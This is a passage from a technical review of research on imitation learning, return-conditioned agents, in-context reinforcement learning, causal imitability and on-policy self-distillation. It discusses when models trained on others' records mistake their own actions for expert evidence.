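The last row shows how much the model's play differed between when it was asked for victory and when it wasn't. If retraining had steadily removed the incoherence, this number should have kept falling, but it ended slightly higher than it began. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that the divergence disappears eventually. Even in the card game, the divergence for the first move rises slightly before it falls.

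The scores show that the model improved, but not why. The retraining games came from a model that was asked for victory, so they were better on average than the original games, and copying better games would raise the scores whether or not incoherence had been the problem. The large improvement in the model's play when it wasn't asked for victory fits this simpler explanation. An experiment could separate the two explanations by retraining one model on its own games and another on equally good games from a different player.

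Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes leave both errors in place to keep a powerful model bad at certain dangerous tasks. In the padlock experiment, retraining for as many steps as the original training removed most of the measured delusion, so further training might be able to undo such a safeguard.

### When the record was lucky

Return-conditioning can also fail when nothing is hidden and there are no later moves to misjudge. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. The first returns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0, so it averages 1. The second always returns 10. Every record with a return of 100 contains the first action, so an agent asked for 100 always chooses it and averages a tenth of what the second would return.

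Retraining on successes doesn't help, because if success means getting 100, every new round of successes also consists entirely of gambles. The theorem of Douglas and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming an all-or-nothing reward, so that maximizing the chance of success also maximizes the average reward. When returns can take many values, asking for a high one replaces the goal of earning the most on average with the goal of reaching a particular number.

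Russo uses a calculation with 100 slot-machine arms to show that the agent's performance depends on the payout threshold that defines success. One arm reliably pays about 0.9. The others average 0.5, but their payouts are often close to 0 or 1. When the threshold is moderately high, conditioning on success favours the reliable arm and works better than using the true reward. When the threshold is very high, it favours the erratic arms, and the agent does worse than the players in the records.

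More data doesn't solve the problem either. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trained Decision Transformers on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles. The best agent won about 60% of its games, and increasing the data from 5% of the records to all of them (5 million steps) made no difference. They then grouped the records so that the groups were independent of the game's random events, and asked for a group's average return instead of a single record's. With this change, the agent won about 80% of its games.

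They also prove when an agent can reliably get what it is asked for. Knowing the target must not change the probability of any response from the environment:

P(next situation | history, action, target) = P(next situation | history, action)

The gamble violates this condition. Its chance of paying 100 is normally 1%, but 100% among the records that returned 100. Yang and colleagues build a similar condition into training and apply it to rewards as well as situations. They tested their method on a two-armed slot machine whose better arm rarely appeared in the records. In one case, the better arm paid out 90% of the time but accounted for only 10% of the recorded pulls, while the other arm paid out 10% of the time. Conditioning on a payout makes an agent pull each arm equally often, which raises its success rate from the recorded players' 18% to 50%. The new method came close to the best possible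 rate of 90%.

The danger depends on how random the environment is and how unusual the target is. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the return an agent is asked for can exceed the average return it gets by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

where ε is the largest probability that the environment departs from its usual response, α is the smallest share of records that reach the target from any starting situation, and H is the number of steps. Each step pays at most 1. If a target is common in the records, a little randomness does little harm. If records reach it only through rare accidents, α is about as small as ε, so the bound is no help even when the environment is almost predictable.

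*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that repeat the Decision Transformer's training step on the agent's own play. It proves that these methods reach optimal policies in environments without randomness and, under certain conditions, stay close to optimal when there is very little. In one of the paper's more random examples, however, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities causes a sudden jump in how often the agent reaches its goals. This doesn't contradict Brun and Sun, whose proof assumes a single, fixed reward. The methods in the 2025 paper train one policy for many goals and label each stretch of play with the goal it reached. When an agent pursuing one goal reaches another by accident, its play is therefore used as a demonstration of how to reach the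 second goal.

Language models avoid some of this trouble when they only write text. As Russo points out, each token a model chooses is added to the sequence, so chance plays no part in the result of that choice. Chance does play a part when the model uses a resource whose responses vary, such as a live search engine.

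## The view that passive data can teach a model to experiment and use tools

Lampinen and colleagues argue that a model can learn a strategy for experimenting from passive data and apply it to new systems, provided that it can act after training. For example, a model trained on records of people trying levers one after another and then using the one that worked could do the same with an unfamiliar door, even though the records don't show which lever opens it.

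### Experiment first, then use the result

Their formal argument concerns a system of n variables, X₁ to Xₙ, in which some variables affect others and no chain of effects leads back to its start. An agent can set any variable to a chosen value and then read all the others. Suppose every expert demonstration has this form:

do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), followed by the best actions for reaching a goal

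The first part is the same list of actions for every system, so an imitator can repeat it on a system it has never seen. Its context then contains the results of its own interventions on each variable, the same kind of evidence the expert used to work out the causes. To choose the best action, it then has to interpret those results correctly, and the records contain many examples of how to do so.

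Self-delusion doesn't arise here. Let θ be the system's causal structure. The expert tests the variables in an order that doesn't depend on θ, then acts on results that the imitator can also see. Given the context, each expert action has the same probability under every θ, so the factor P(a | θ) cancels from the posterior over θ.

The argument shows that the agent has all the information it needs. A network could still memorise which actions tended to work in training instead of learning the general procedure.

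### A link that never appeared in training

To check for this, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent by behaviour cloning on systems of five variables, A to E. The links between variables, their strengths and the amount of noise changed in every episode. The agent had five steps to experiment, and in each it set one variable to 4 or −4. It then had to make a named variable as large as possible.

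In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the tests, either D was the best variable to change to raise E, or the best variable affected E through D. An agent that had memorised the usual causes of E would have ignored D, but the trained agent earned close to the maximum reward.

Simple rules can also do well at this task, such as repeating whichever experiment produced the highest value of E. The researchers compared the agent with two rules of this kind and two that used only correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's more closely than any of the four rules' choices did.

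Versions of the agent that could only watch a new system's variables fluctuate did much worse than those that could experiment. The agent also needed varied training records. The original training set allowed 1,277 patterns of links. When the researchers cut this to 428, the agent did less well on the withheld link, and with 195 it generalised poorly and showed signs of overfitting.

Testing every variable becomes impractical as systems grow. A second experiment used ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode, and a cue marked them. The expert tested only the marked variables. The researchers withheld some sets of five from training, and the agent soon learned to test each marked variable in those sets exactly once and none of the others. The researchers call this adaptive experimentation, but the agent was adapting to a cue. The test didn't require the harder skill of choosing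 each experiment based on the previous result.

### Explanations, and a language model without fine-tuning

The next task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these dimensions, but it wasn't told which dimension mattered. In three practice trials, it could use a wand to change one feature of an object, then pick up an object and see whether it earned a reward. In the final trial, it had no wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different dimension.

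The agent learned this from an expert's records and did equally well on combinations of features that the records had left out. During training it also had to predict short explanations of the results, such as that shape was the correct dimension. Without these explanations it learned and generalised much less well, although the expert's actions were the same.

In a related test, the rewarded object in the training records was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so it was impossible to tell from the rewards which dimension mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when no object was unique in all three dimensions, and the same happened with colour and texture. Explanations can thus resolve an ambiguity left by the recorded actions and rewards. But the agents got the answer from whoever wrote the explanations, rather than by experimenting.

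Lampinen and colleagues then turned the wand game into text for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four complete games in which the correct dimension was always one of the same two, and the test game used the third. Chinchilla succeeded on the new dimension when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they showed only actions and results. With explanations, it still scored far above the 25% chance rate when the researchers added a fourth object to the final choice.

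This 2023 experiment is one of the clearer tests of a purely passive language model, but it gave the model, Chinchilla, a lot of help. The researchers tried ten candidate prompts for each condition and kept the one that scored best on 20 practice games. Chinchilla picked each action from a short list. The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture, so Chinchilla could copy a fixed routine. When the researchers used an expert that stopped testing once it had found the answer, and made texture the withheld dimension, performance collapsed. None of those examples showed a test of texture, and none included more than one failed experiment.

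### Copying a learner

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Algorithm Distillation, a method that imitates a program while it is still learning, because an expert who already knows the answer has no reason to search for it. The researchers ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first attempts to its final skill. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a long stretch of the preceding history. To predict well, the transformer had to anticipate how behaviour improves after rewards and failures. During use, its weights stayed fixed, and it learned each new task only by adding its own attempts to its context.

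One task, Dark Room, is a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent is given its position and gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. A harder version hides a key and a door, which gives 6,561 combinations of positions. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and still became nearly optimal on mostly unseen ones. In a three-dimensional maze with images as input, it came within 13% of the performance of an agent that had practised for a billion steps.

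For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained a second transformer in the same way on records of experts that had finished learning. It failed to explore or improve in most of the tasks. When they started it off with a record of mediocre play, it stayed about as mediocre, while the transformer trained on learning histories kept improving until it was close to optimal. That model needed two to four episodes in its input at once to learn a nearly optimal procedure.

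Self-delusion could explain why the expert-trained model failed. As in the game with two boxes, the experts knew where the goal was, but the model's context didn't include its location. However, the expert records also contained no examples of searching, so even a model with correct beliefs might have failed, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

A learning algorithm starts with no information about the task and chooses actions based on its own experience. If the context contains all of that experience, the actions reveal nothing further about the task. This holds for the simplest experiment by Laskin and colleagues, in which the transformer copied a standard rule for choosing among ten slot-machine arms. The good arms were usually odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test, but the transformer still did nearly as well as the rule it had copied.

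For Dark Room the condition holds only roughly. The source algorithm trained 100 copies of the agent together, but each saved history contained the experience of only one copy. A copy could therefore head straight for a goal that another had found, and its history would not show why. Reasons could also be missing in a variant where the researchers kept only every tenth episode so that the transformer would learn faster than its source. These gaps probably did little harm, because a single visit to a square shows whether it is the goal. They could do more harm with a slot machine that pays out at random.

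Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that long histories require. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) replaces the transformer with Mamba, a network whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the history rather than to its square. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) compresses older experience into a fixed number of internal tokens. Its model matched the final performance of the standard method with a much shorter context.

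### When the records carry no hidden hints

The *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* learns to predict actions that come from a different source than the actions in its context. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave the model a set of recorded actions and rewards from one task and trained it to predict the best action for that task. Someone who knew the best action supplied it as the label, but the recorded actions could be random. In use, the model starts with an empty record, samples an action from its own prediction, adds the result to the record and repeats.

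Lee and colleagues state exactly what the records must satisfy. They call a record *compliant* if each action depends only on the earlier part of the record and the current situation, and on nothing else about the task. The connection with self-delusion is clearest for a slot machine. Write D for a record of actions aᵢ and rewards rᵢ, and θ for the task. Then:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | earlier record, θ) × P(rᵢ | θ, aᵢ)

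In a compliant record, the middle factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels. Ortega and colleagues say an agent must remove this factor for its own actions. Here it is already absent from the training data, so ordinary prediction gives the right belief. Lee and colleagues prove that a model that fits such data perfectly behaves exactly like Thompson sampling, whichever compliant method produced the records.

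On slot machines with five arms, the trained model did as well over 500 pulls as Thompson sampling and another standard method, although nobody had trained it to explore. In a 10-by-10 Dark Room, it earned 61.5 points on average when given records of random play that had averaged 1.1. The model also outperformed the algorithm that generated its training data. That algorithm ignored similarities between arms, but the model learned to exploit them and nearly matched a method designed to do so. It could do this because its training labels were the true best arms, not the algorithm's choices.

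Lee and colleagues also trained a model on records containing varying amounts of expert play. These records aren't compliant, because an expert's choice depends on the answer. On new logs that included expert choices, this model behaved like a cautious method that penalizes rarely tried arms. This works well on an expert's log, where a frequently pulled arm is likely to be good. An agent that treated a log of its own pulls the same way would favor an arm because it had pulled that arm often. The comparison used logs produced by others, so it doesn't measure how much harm this would do.

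The theory relies on the same effect for tasks in which one episode takes many steps. Within an episode, the model treats its own earlier moves as if an expert who knew the task had made them. This commits it to one hypothesis until the episode ends, which prevents the wavering that slowed the agent in Ortega and Braun's counterexample. After the episode, the model stops treating the moves as an expert's and keeps only the results.

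These proofs assume a perfect fit, which trained networks don't achieve. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two properties that any exact Bayesian method of this kind must have. Reordering the same pulls and payouts should leave the next choice unchanged, and a model's beliefs should not drift on average when it imagines its own future pulls and payouts. The original method and two variants lacked the first property. Both variants that could be tested for the second lacked it, even where their decisions closely tracked Thompson sampling. But neither test detects self-delusion. The conditioning model in the earlier five-arm example would pass both, because it applies Bayes' rule consistently to a wrong assumption about who chose the pulls.

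In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 209 training tasks, including robot control, heating systems and driving, and held back 46 others for testing. Given up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations, the model reached between 78% and 102% of the demonstrators' performance in four of the ten domains, but it was learning from somebody else's actions. When it started with an empty context, it nearly matched the demonstrators in its first episode on training tasks in four domains, which suggests that it recognised the task more than it learned by trial and error.

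The records for *Vintix II* don't strictly meet the condition in the proof. The researchers produced them by adding varying amounts of noise to the actions of demonstrators already trained on each task. The noise hides some of what the demonstrators had learned, but the actions still depend on that learning.

### Tools that a model has to discover

Slot machines and dark rooms have few possible actions, but a model that works with real software may have more than a hundred tools, and it can't learn from a tool it never tries. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, met this problem with an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing, or by calling tools that do the work of many clicks in one step. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that hardly ever called a tool even when one would have helped.

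One computer-use agent was first trained on synthetic demonstrations, made from recordings of people and programs using a mouse and keyboard. A language model invented tools that would have replaced some of the clicks, and each invented call had to lead to a screen that the original recording had reached. The agent learned to imitate these edited recordings, then practised single decisions about when to switch between clicking and tools, and finally trained with reinforcement learning on a live computer.

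When the researchers skipped the stages that used the edited recordings, the agent still got better at its tasks through reinforcement learning, but it called almost no tools for most of the training. The reward included a bonus for using tools where they helped, but the bonus couldn't reinforce an action the agent almost never took. Brun and Sun's theorem describes the extreme case, in which repeated success never introduces an action that the starting policy lacks.

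The full sequence raised the share of completed tasks from 28.2% to 46.9%. The stages that used edited recordings raised it to 38.1%, and practice on a live computer added the rest. These early stages included some reinforcement learning on recorded decisions, so their gains can't be attributed to imitation alone. The result still supports Lampinen and colleagues on the strategy question: passive records, even of imaginary tools, can give an agent a habit that makes later practice useful. It provides little evidence about how the agent interprets its own calls.

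In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to find out what their tools did by trying them. In one set of problems, the researchers hid the names and instructions of ordinary software functions. In another, the model played chess by choosing among engines without knowing which was strongest or which suited each phase of the game. In a third, it searched for obscure facts with several search engines that covered different subjects.

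They also built a method for learning from use without changing any weights. An agent attempts a problem, then a second model reads the transcript and rewrites the tools' instructions for the next attempt. The table gives results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, as both the agent and the second model. The chess scores are the percentage of turns on which it chose the best engine, and the others are the percentage of problems it solved.

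| Tools | Instructions missing | After learning from use | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a description but no parameter names | 0 | 86 | 95 |
| Chess engines for different phases of the game | 23.5 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Chess engines of different strengths | 24.9 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Nine specialised search engines | 18.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| The same nine and a general search engine | 21.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

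On the function-calling problems, GPT-5 without help kept calling functions with no inputs and solved nothing, although each call returned feedback. Most of the difficulty disappeared once the second model had turned that feedback into written instructions. The second model didn't see the correct answers to these problems. For chess and search, it worked from separate training problems and had the correct answers or a score to guide it.

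The method recovered far less when a single result gave little information about the tool. A missing input produces an error at once, but a lost chess game is weak evidence about which engine caused the loss. Ortega and colleagues' theory would predict this pattern, though the chess problem is also harder. Because GPT-5 had already gone through reinforcement learning, these results concern what a model can learn without changing its weights and can't show what passive training alone would achieve.

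### Searching for an answer and forming a new idea

Critics of the optimistic view accept that a model with fixed weights can carry out a search, but they deny that imitation can teach open-ended continual learning, in which each new idea helps the learner form the next. Suppose a transformer learns to predict every move another network makes while learning the video game Breakout over a million steps. The other network improved because an algorithm kept changing its weights. The transformer's weights are fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary internal activity. Critics expect it to copy the levels of play it has seen, but not to keep improving for another ten million steps as the original learner might.

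Critics object on practical grounds. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the learning algorithm among them and keep running it, whereas a transformer can represent only computations that fit into its layers. Critics accept that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning within its context, but doubt that it can do so for millions of steps that build on one another.

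Critics make the same point about language models with a thought experiment. Somebody removes all linear algebra from the training text, trains a model on what remains and then puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context. To understand eigenvectors, the model first has to understand matrices and how to multiply them. A person would spend weeks learning this and retain it, whereas the model has to make sense of the books afresh for every token it writes, in a fixed number of layers. Critics predict that the model could not extend the subject.

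The main reply is that a model can write notes. Each token it writes carries the result of a full pass through the network back to the first layer, so the number of steps in its reasoning isn't limited by the number of layers. A model could write an explanation of matrices that suits it, then rely on that explanation when it reaches eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could reward the notes that help. Critics answer that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that notes are only more text for the same fixed network to read.

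Other replies narrow the objection. One is that the problem lies in the transformer, not in imitation, since a network that updates a very large memory at every step could in principle carry out a long learning process, though critics doubt that training would find one in practice. Another is that much valuable work, including AI research, may need few concepts that aren't already in the training data.

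The experiments with learning histories don't settle whether passive data can teach a model to experiment. Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned faster than its source algorithm, but the source ended slightly ahead. The transformer may have been faster because it had learned how to learn, or because it had already learned from its training data what solutions look like. A better test would cut off the training records while the source was still improving, then check whether the transformer found strategies that are absent from them.

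In Thompson sampling, evidence shifts belief among hypotheses that the agent already has, and a hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero. A learned search procedure works the same way. The possible answers are the squares of a grid or the arms of a slot machine, and the agent uses experience to choose among them. Building new knowledge means adding hypotheses, and this difference helps explain the disagreement. Lampinen and colleagues' agent went a little beyond its records when it inferred that D affected E, but it had seen many other links of the same kind. A new field of mathematics would require concepts that are not rearrangements of familiar ones, and none of the experiments above tests whether an agent can form them.

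In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people can't carry AI far beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn continually from long streams of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of human judgements of each answer. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker, which could reject its mistakes without anyone having to demonstrate the right proof.

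## How much depends on what the demonstrators knew

In Ortega and colleagues' slot machine problem, the expert knew which arm was best before the first pull, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' expert acted only on results that the imitator could also see. The findings of both papers can therefore be correct for their own data. It remains unclear how much hidden knowledge it takes to mislead an imitator, and how good the feedback must be to correct the imitator.

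### One random arm, repeated

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues studied this question with another five-armed slot machine in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). In each run, one arm is correct. The expert knows which one and pulls it with probability 1 − e, and otherwise pulls one of the others at random. After every pull, a signal marks the arm as correct or incorrect, but is wrong with probability f.

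They simulated two imitators that knew these probabilities and remembered every pull and signal. The off-policy imitator treated its own past pulls as if the expert had made them, and the on-policy imitator treated them as interventions. For many combinations of e and f, they ran each imitator for 2,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 trials.

The on-policy imitator matched the expert except at f = 0.5, where the feedback was uninformative. The off-policy imitator matched the expert in some settings, but a slight change in e or f could make it fail completely. When it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, so even after 2,000 steps of feedback it was right only 20% of the time, the same as guessing. Repeating an earlier action regardless of the feedback it brings is called *latching*.

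### Where the switch happens

A short calculation from the model shows where the imitator should start to latch. Suppose there are K arms and the off-policy imitator keeps pulling a wrong one. Each pull changes the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that this arm is correct rather than the truly correct one.

The imitator counts the pull as the expert's choice. An expert pulls an arm with probability 1 − e if it is correct and e/(K − 1) if it isn't, so the pull adds ln[(K − 1)(1 − e)/e] to the log odds. The feedback then moves them by ln[(1 − f)/f], down after "incorrect" and up after "correct". Since a wrong arm gets "incorrect" with probability 1 − f, feedback subtracts (1 − 2f) ln[(1 − f)/f] on average. The wrong arm therefore stays attractive when

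ln[(K − 1)(1 − e)/e] > (1 − 2f) ln[(1 − f)/f]

Ortega and colleagues' slot machine has K = 5, e = 0.4 and f = 0.25. The left side is then 1.79 and the right side only 0.55, so the imitator latches. Each pull of a wrong arm multiplies its odds by about 3.5 on average. If f were 0.02 instead, the right side would be 3.74. Each pull would then divide the odds by about seven, and the imitator would soon move on.

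The calculation also explains why the change is so abrupt. A net gain of just 0.1 per pull adds up to 200 over 2,000 pulls, which amounts to certainty, while a net loss of the same size makes the imitator abandon the arm just as surely. The on-policy imitator leaves out the left side, so any informative feedback eventually lowers its belief in a wrong arm.

The left side is also zero when the demonstrator knows nothing. A demonstrator who pulls all five arms equally often has e = 0.8, so the logarithm is ln 1 = 0. Lampinen and colleagues' routine experiments and Lee and colleagues' compliant records are safe for the same reason.

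In the simulation by Swamy and colleagues, the imitator had probability e of playing an arm other than the one it had chosen. This helps it recover, because an accidental pull of the correct arm counts as an expert's choice and usually brings good feedback too. With five arms and e = 0.4, the right side of the inequality then has to exceed only (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.6 + 0.1) × 1.79 = 1.28. This doesn't change the outcome of either example above. The table gives the feedback error at which latching should begin.

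| Expert's error rate (e) | Repeating one arm | Also playing other arms at rate e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 10% | 14% |
| 60% | 18% | 27% |
| 80% (random pulls) | never | never |

This agrees with the paper's plot, where the off-policy imitator succeeded over a wider range of feedback errors as the expert became less reliable. Swamy and colleagues explain that a less reliable expert's records look more like those of a learner who pulls arms at random. A passive imitator can therefore do worse when it learns from a better expert. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the feedback needs to be right about 97% of the time to prevent latching.

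The paper also proves guarantees for a broader class of problems in which a hidden fact stays fixed for a whole episode and the history eventually reveals it. An on-policy imitator's long-run shortfall depends on its eventual error rate multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. The off-policy guarantee depends on the sum of all the imitator's errors, including the earliest ones. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a walker who steps off a cliff at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The risk shrinks with each step, but the walker is still certain to fall eventually and earns nothing afterwards. Nothing is hidden from this walker, so the example shows that early mistakes can be permanent, not that hidden knowledge causes them.

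### Robots with a hidden target speed

Swamy and colleagues also tested trained networks on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed that changed each episode. In the HalfCheetah task, the expert knew the target speed, but the imitator could sense only whether it was running faster or slower than the target. A few steps of history should therefore have helped. Behaviour cloning from 25 demonstrations did poorly without history, and it did worse on average when the network also saw the preceding states and actions. An on-policy method, in which the expert labelled the situations the imitator reached, did not get sharply worse with history and eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it.

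In the Ant task, the imitator learned the target speed after 200 steps. Access to history again made the cloned policy worse but reduced the on-policy method's error in predicting the expert.

These results fit the slot-machine theory but don't rule out other explanations. The on-policy method was trained with expert labels on about 200 runs that weren't in the cloned policy's training data, so it had more information as well as a different kind. Hidden knowledge can't explain any errors in the Ant task after step 200, and an imitator can learn to repeat itself even when nothing is hidden. The scores come from only four training runs per method.

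### When imitation is possible at all

Swamy and colleagues let the imitator make mistakes at first, as long as it eventually matches the demonstrator. Causal theorists have studied the stricter question of when an imitator can match the demonstrator's results from the start, using only records. They assume a known causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim show when an imitator can match a demonstrator's results on a single decision. The imitator must be able to observe a set of facts, Z, that accounts for every link between the demonstrator's action and the outcome except the action's own effect. It can then get the same results by choosing each action as often as the demonstrator did given Z. If no such set exists, no policy computed from the records will match the demonstrator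 in every world that fits the causal diagram.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to a horn and always does the right thing. The positions in front of, behind and to the side of the driver's car each contain another car with probability 1/2, and the horn sounds when the number of these other cars is odd. An imitator without a microphone can do equally well if its cameras cover all three positions, because it can work out whether the horn is sounding. Without a side camera, it is right only half the time, whatever policy it follows. So an imitator doesn't need the demonstrator's senses if it can reconstruct what they detected.

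A series of decisions adds a difficulty closely related to self-delusion. In another of their examples, two hidden coins each land on 0 or 1. The demonstrator sees the first coin and plays its value. A signal then shows 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the demonstrator plays that value too. The outcome is good if the two plays and the second coin add up to an even number, as they always do for the demonstrator.

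The imitator can copy the second play perfectly because it sees the same signal. But it has to guess the first, and then succeeds only half the time. In the demonstrator's records, the first play reveals the first coin and, combined with the signal, the second. When the imitator makes the same play, the play is a guess and reveals nothing about either coin.

Later decisions can also make up for earlier ones. If the last action alone determines the outcome and depends only on facts the imitator can see, an unavoidable mistake at an earlier step does no harm. Kumor and colleagues combine these cases into a test that works backwards from the final action. They prove that imitation is possible exactly when the diagram passes the test. The test differs from the standard causal criterion for a series of actions, which the coin example passes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026)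 restates the imitation test and gives examples where the two produce different results.

Knowledge that the demonstrator has and the imitator lacks may matter only some of the time. In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) consider a driver who adjusts to a speed limit that the records leave out. An imitator learns an average speed, which may be too fast on a winding road and too slow on a motorway. In heavy traffic, however, the limit doesn't affect the driver's speed, and the imitator can match it. Taking such exceptions into account makes imitation possible in more cases, but Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding whether it is possible becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

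Records can also contain disturbances that even the expert didn't see. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline pricing as an example. Experts know about seasons and events that are missing from the data, but changing operating costs also move the final price without their knowledge. A cloned policy mistakes the effect of these costs for the experts' judgement. If the disturbances simply add to the action and those more than k steps apart are unrelated, older history can separate the two. The learner looks for a policy whose errors average zero given everything recorded up to k steps ago:

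E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

Here aₜ is the recorded action, hₜ the history so far and π(hₜ) the policy's action. This removes the bias caused by the disturbances. But the target policy is still the expert's average action given a history the expert produced, so this alone doesn't stop an agent from treating its own past actions as an expert's.

All these results concern exact imitation or depend on assumptions about the missing facts, and an imitator that fails the exact test can still be useful. In the maze task described earlier, Tagor and colleagues used the sequential test to decide which readings the ant-like robot should rely on, keeping position, joint angles and velocities and discarding the compass. They argue that when the robot can't observe its own orientation, it can't imitate the expert exactly, but these readings still let it approximate the expert well. The tests also need a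 causal diagram, which is a more serious limitation for language models because nobody has a diagram of what people knew when they wrote the text on the web.

### Models that learn from a copy shown the answer

Developers can control what a demonstrator knows when it is another copy of the model. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a student model attempts a problem. A teacher, usually a copy of the same model, also sees *privileged information*, such as a worked solution, that the student will not have in use. As in Beam's on-policy distillation, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the attempt. The approach needs neither a larger teacher nor many long attempts per problem. Robert and Qader (2026) count more than two hundred works on it in *One Symptom, Three Levers*.

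The student learns from situations it brought about itself, so this tests hidden knowledge without the usual mismatch between training and use. The analogy with the slot machine isn't exact, because a mathematical problem determines its solution, and the student lacks that solution only until it has worked it out.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five models that reason at length before answering. They trained each model on 15,000 problems and tested it on three mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts per problem. The average score of every model fell, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. The largest loss was a 17% relative drop for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. The table compares different teachers for that model.

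| Teacher | Shown the solution? | Student's average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 37.2 |
| Larger model | No | 39.2 |
| Larger model | Yes | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8 |

The two rows for the larger model are the most informative, because they differ only in the information given to the teacher. The student improved when the teacher was given just the problem and got worse when the teacher was also given the solution. The student of the informed teacher also wrote "wait" about a third less often, while the other student's use of the word hardly changed. In one attempt that ended correctly, the informed teacher gave much lower probabilities than the student did to the words the student used to reconsider its work. Having the solution makes expressions of doubt less likely in the teacher's predictions, but the student needs to doubt its work to find its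 mistakes.

With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the student models did as well after training as before, or better. They did worse only when allowed to reason for much longer. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution. On a number puzzle, two models that answer without a long reasoning stage improved slightly.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much seeing a solution changes a model's writing. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it usually got wrong. Without help, it answered 30% correctly and averaged 182.5 words expressing uncertainty, such as "wait" and "maybe", per answer. With the full solution in its prompt, it answered 98% correctly and averaged 8.8 such words.

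The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, which is ordinary behaviour cloning. Before this training, the model scored 54.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored 51.0% after training on answers it had written without help, and 20.2% after training on answers it had written with the solution in view. The two sets of answers differed in whether the solution was available, but also in length, since answers written with the solution were about one-sixth as long.

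Two other tests suggest that losing expressions of doubt is harmful in itself. Kim and colleagues penalised uncertainty words during ordinary reinforcement learning, with no informed teacher. Accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by much of the same team, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on its own reasoning with the expressions of uncertainty suppressed. The model's AIME score fell from 50% to 30%. This is a difference of only six problems out of 30, but three other models also got worse.

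Confident reasoning helps when the problems are alike. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-distillation improved results on a chemistry dataset with six types of question. In their own experiments with up to 128 mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly raised the score on those problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. At 512 problems it began to fall behind ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model did badly on competition problems it hadn't trained on. A student that trains repeatedly on the same few problems can memorise what the teacher knew, which doesn't help it solve new ones.

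Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) complicate this explanation in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, finding that much of the students' improvement did not depend on what the teacher knew. They wrote six versions of the privileged information for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a complete record of someone's reasoning, and added a control in which the teacher saw nothing extra. The students gave short, direct answers during training, and the researchers tested them with long reasoning switched on. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points from the uninformed teacher and 1.7 from a teacher shown the answer to a different problem. A polished solution, the best of the six versions, raised the gain to 3.1 points, but the extra benefit was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

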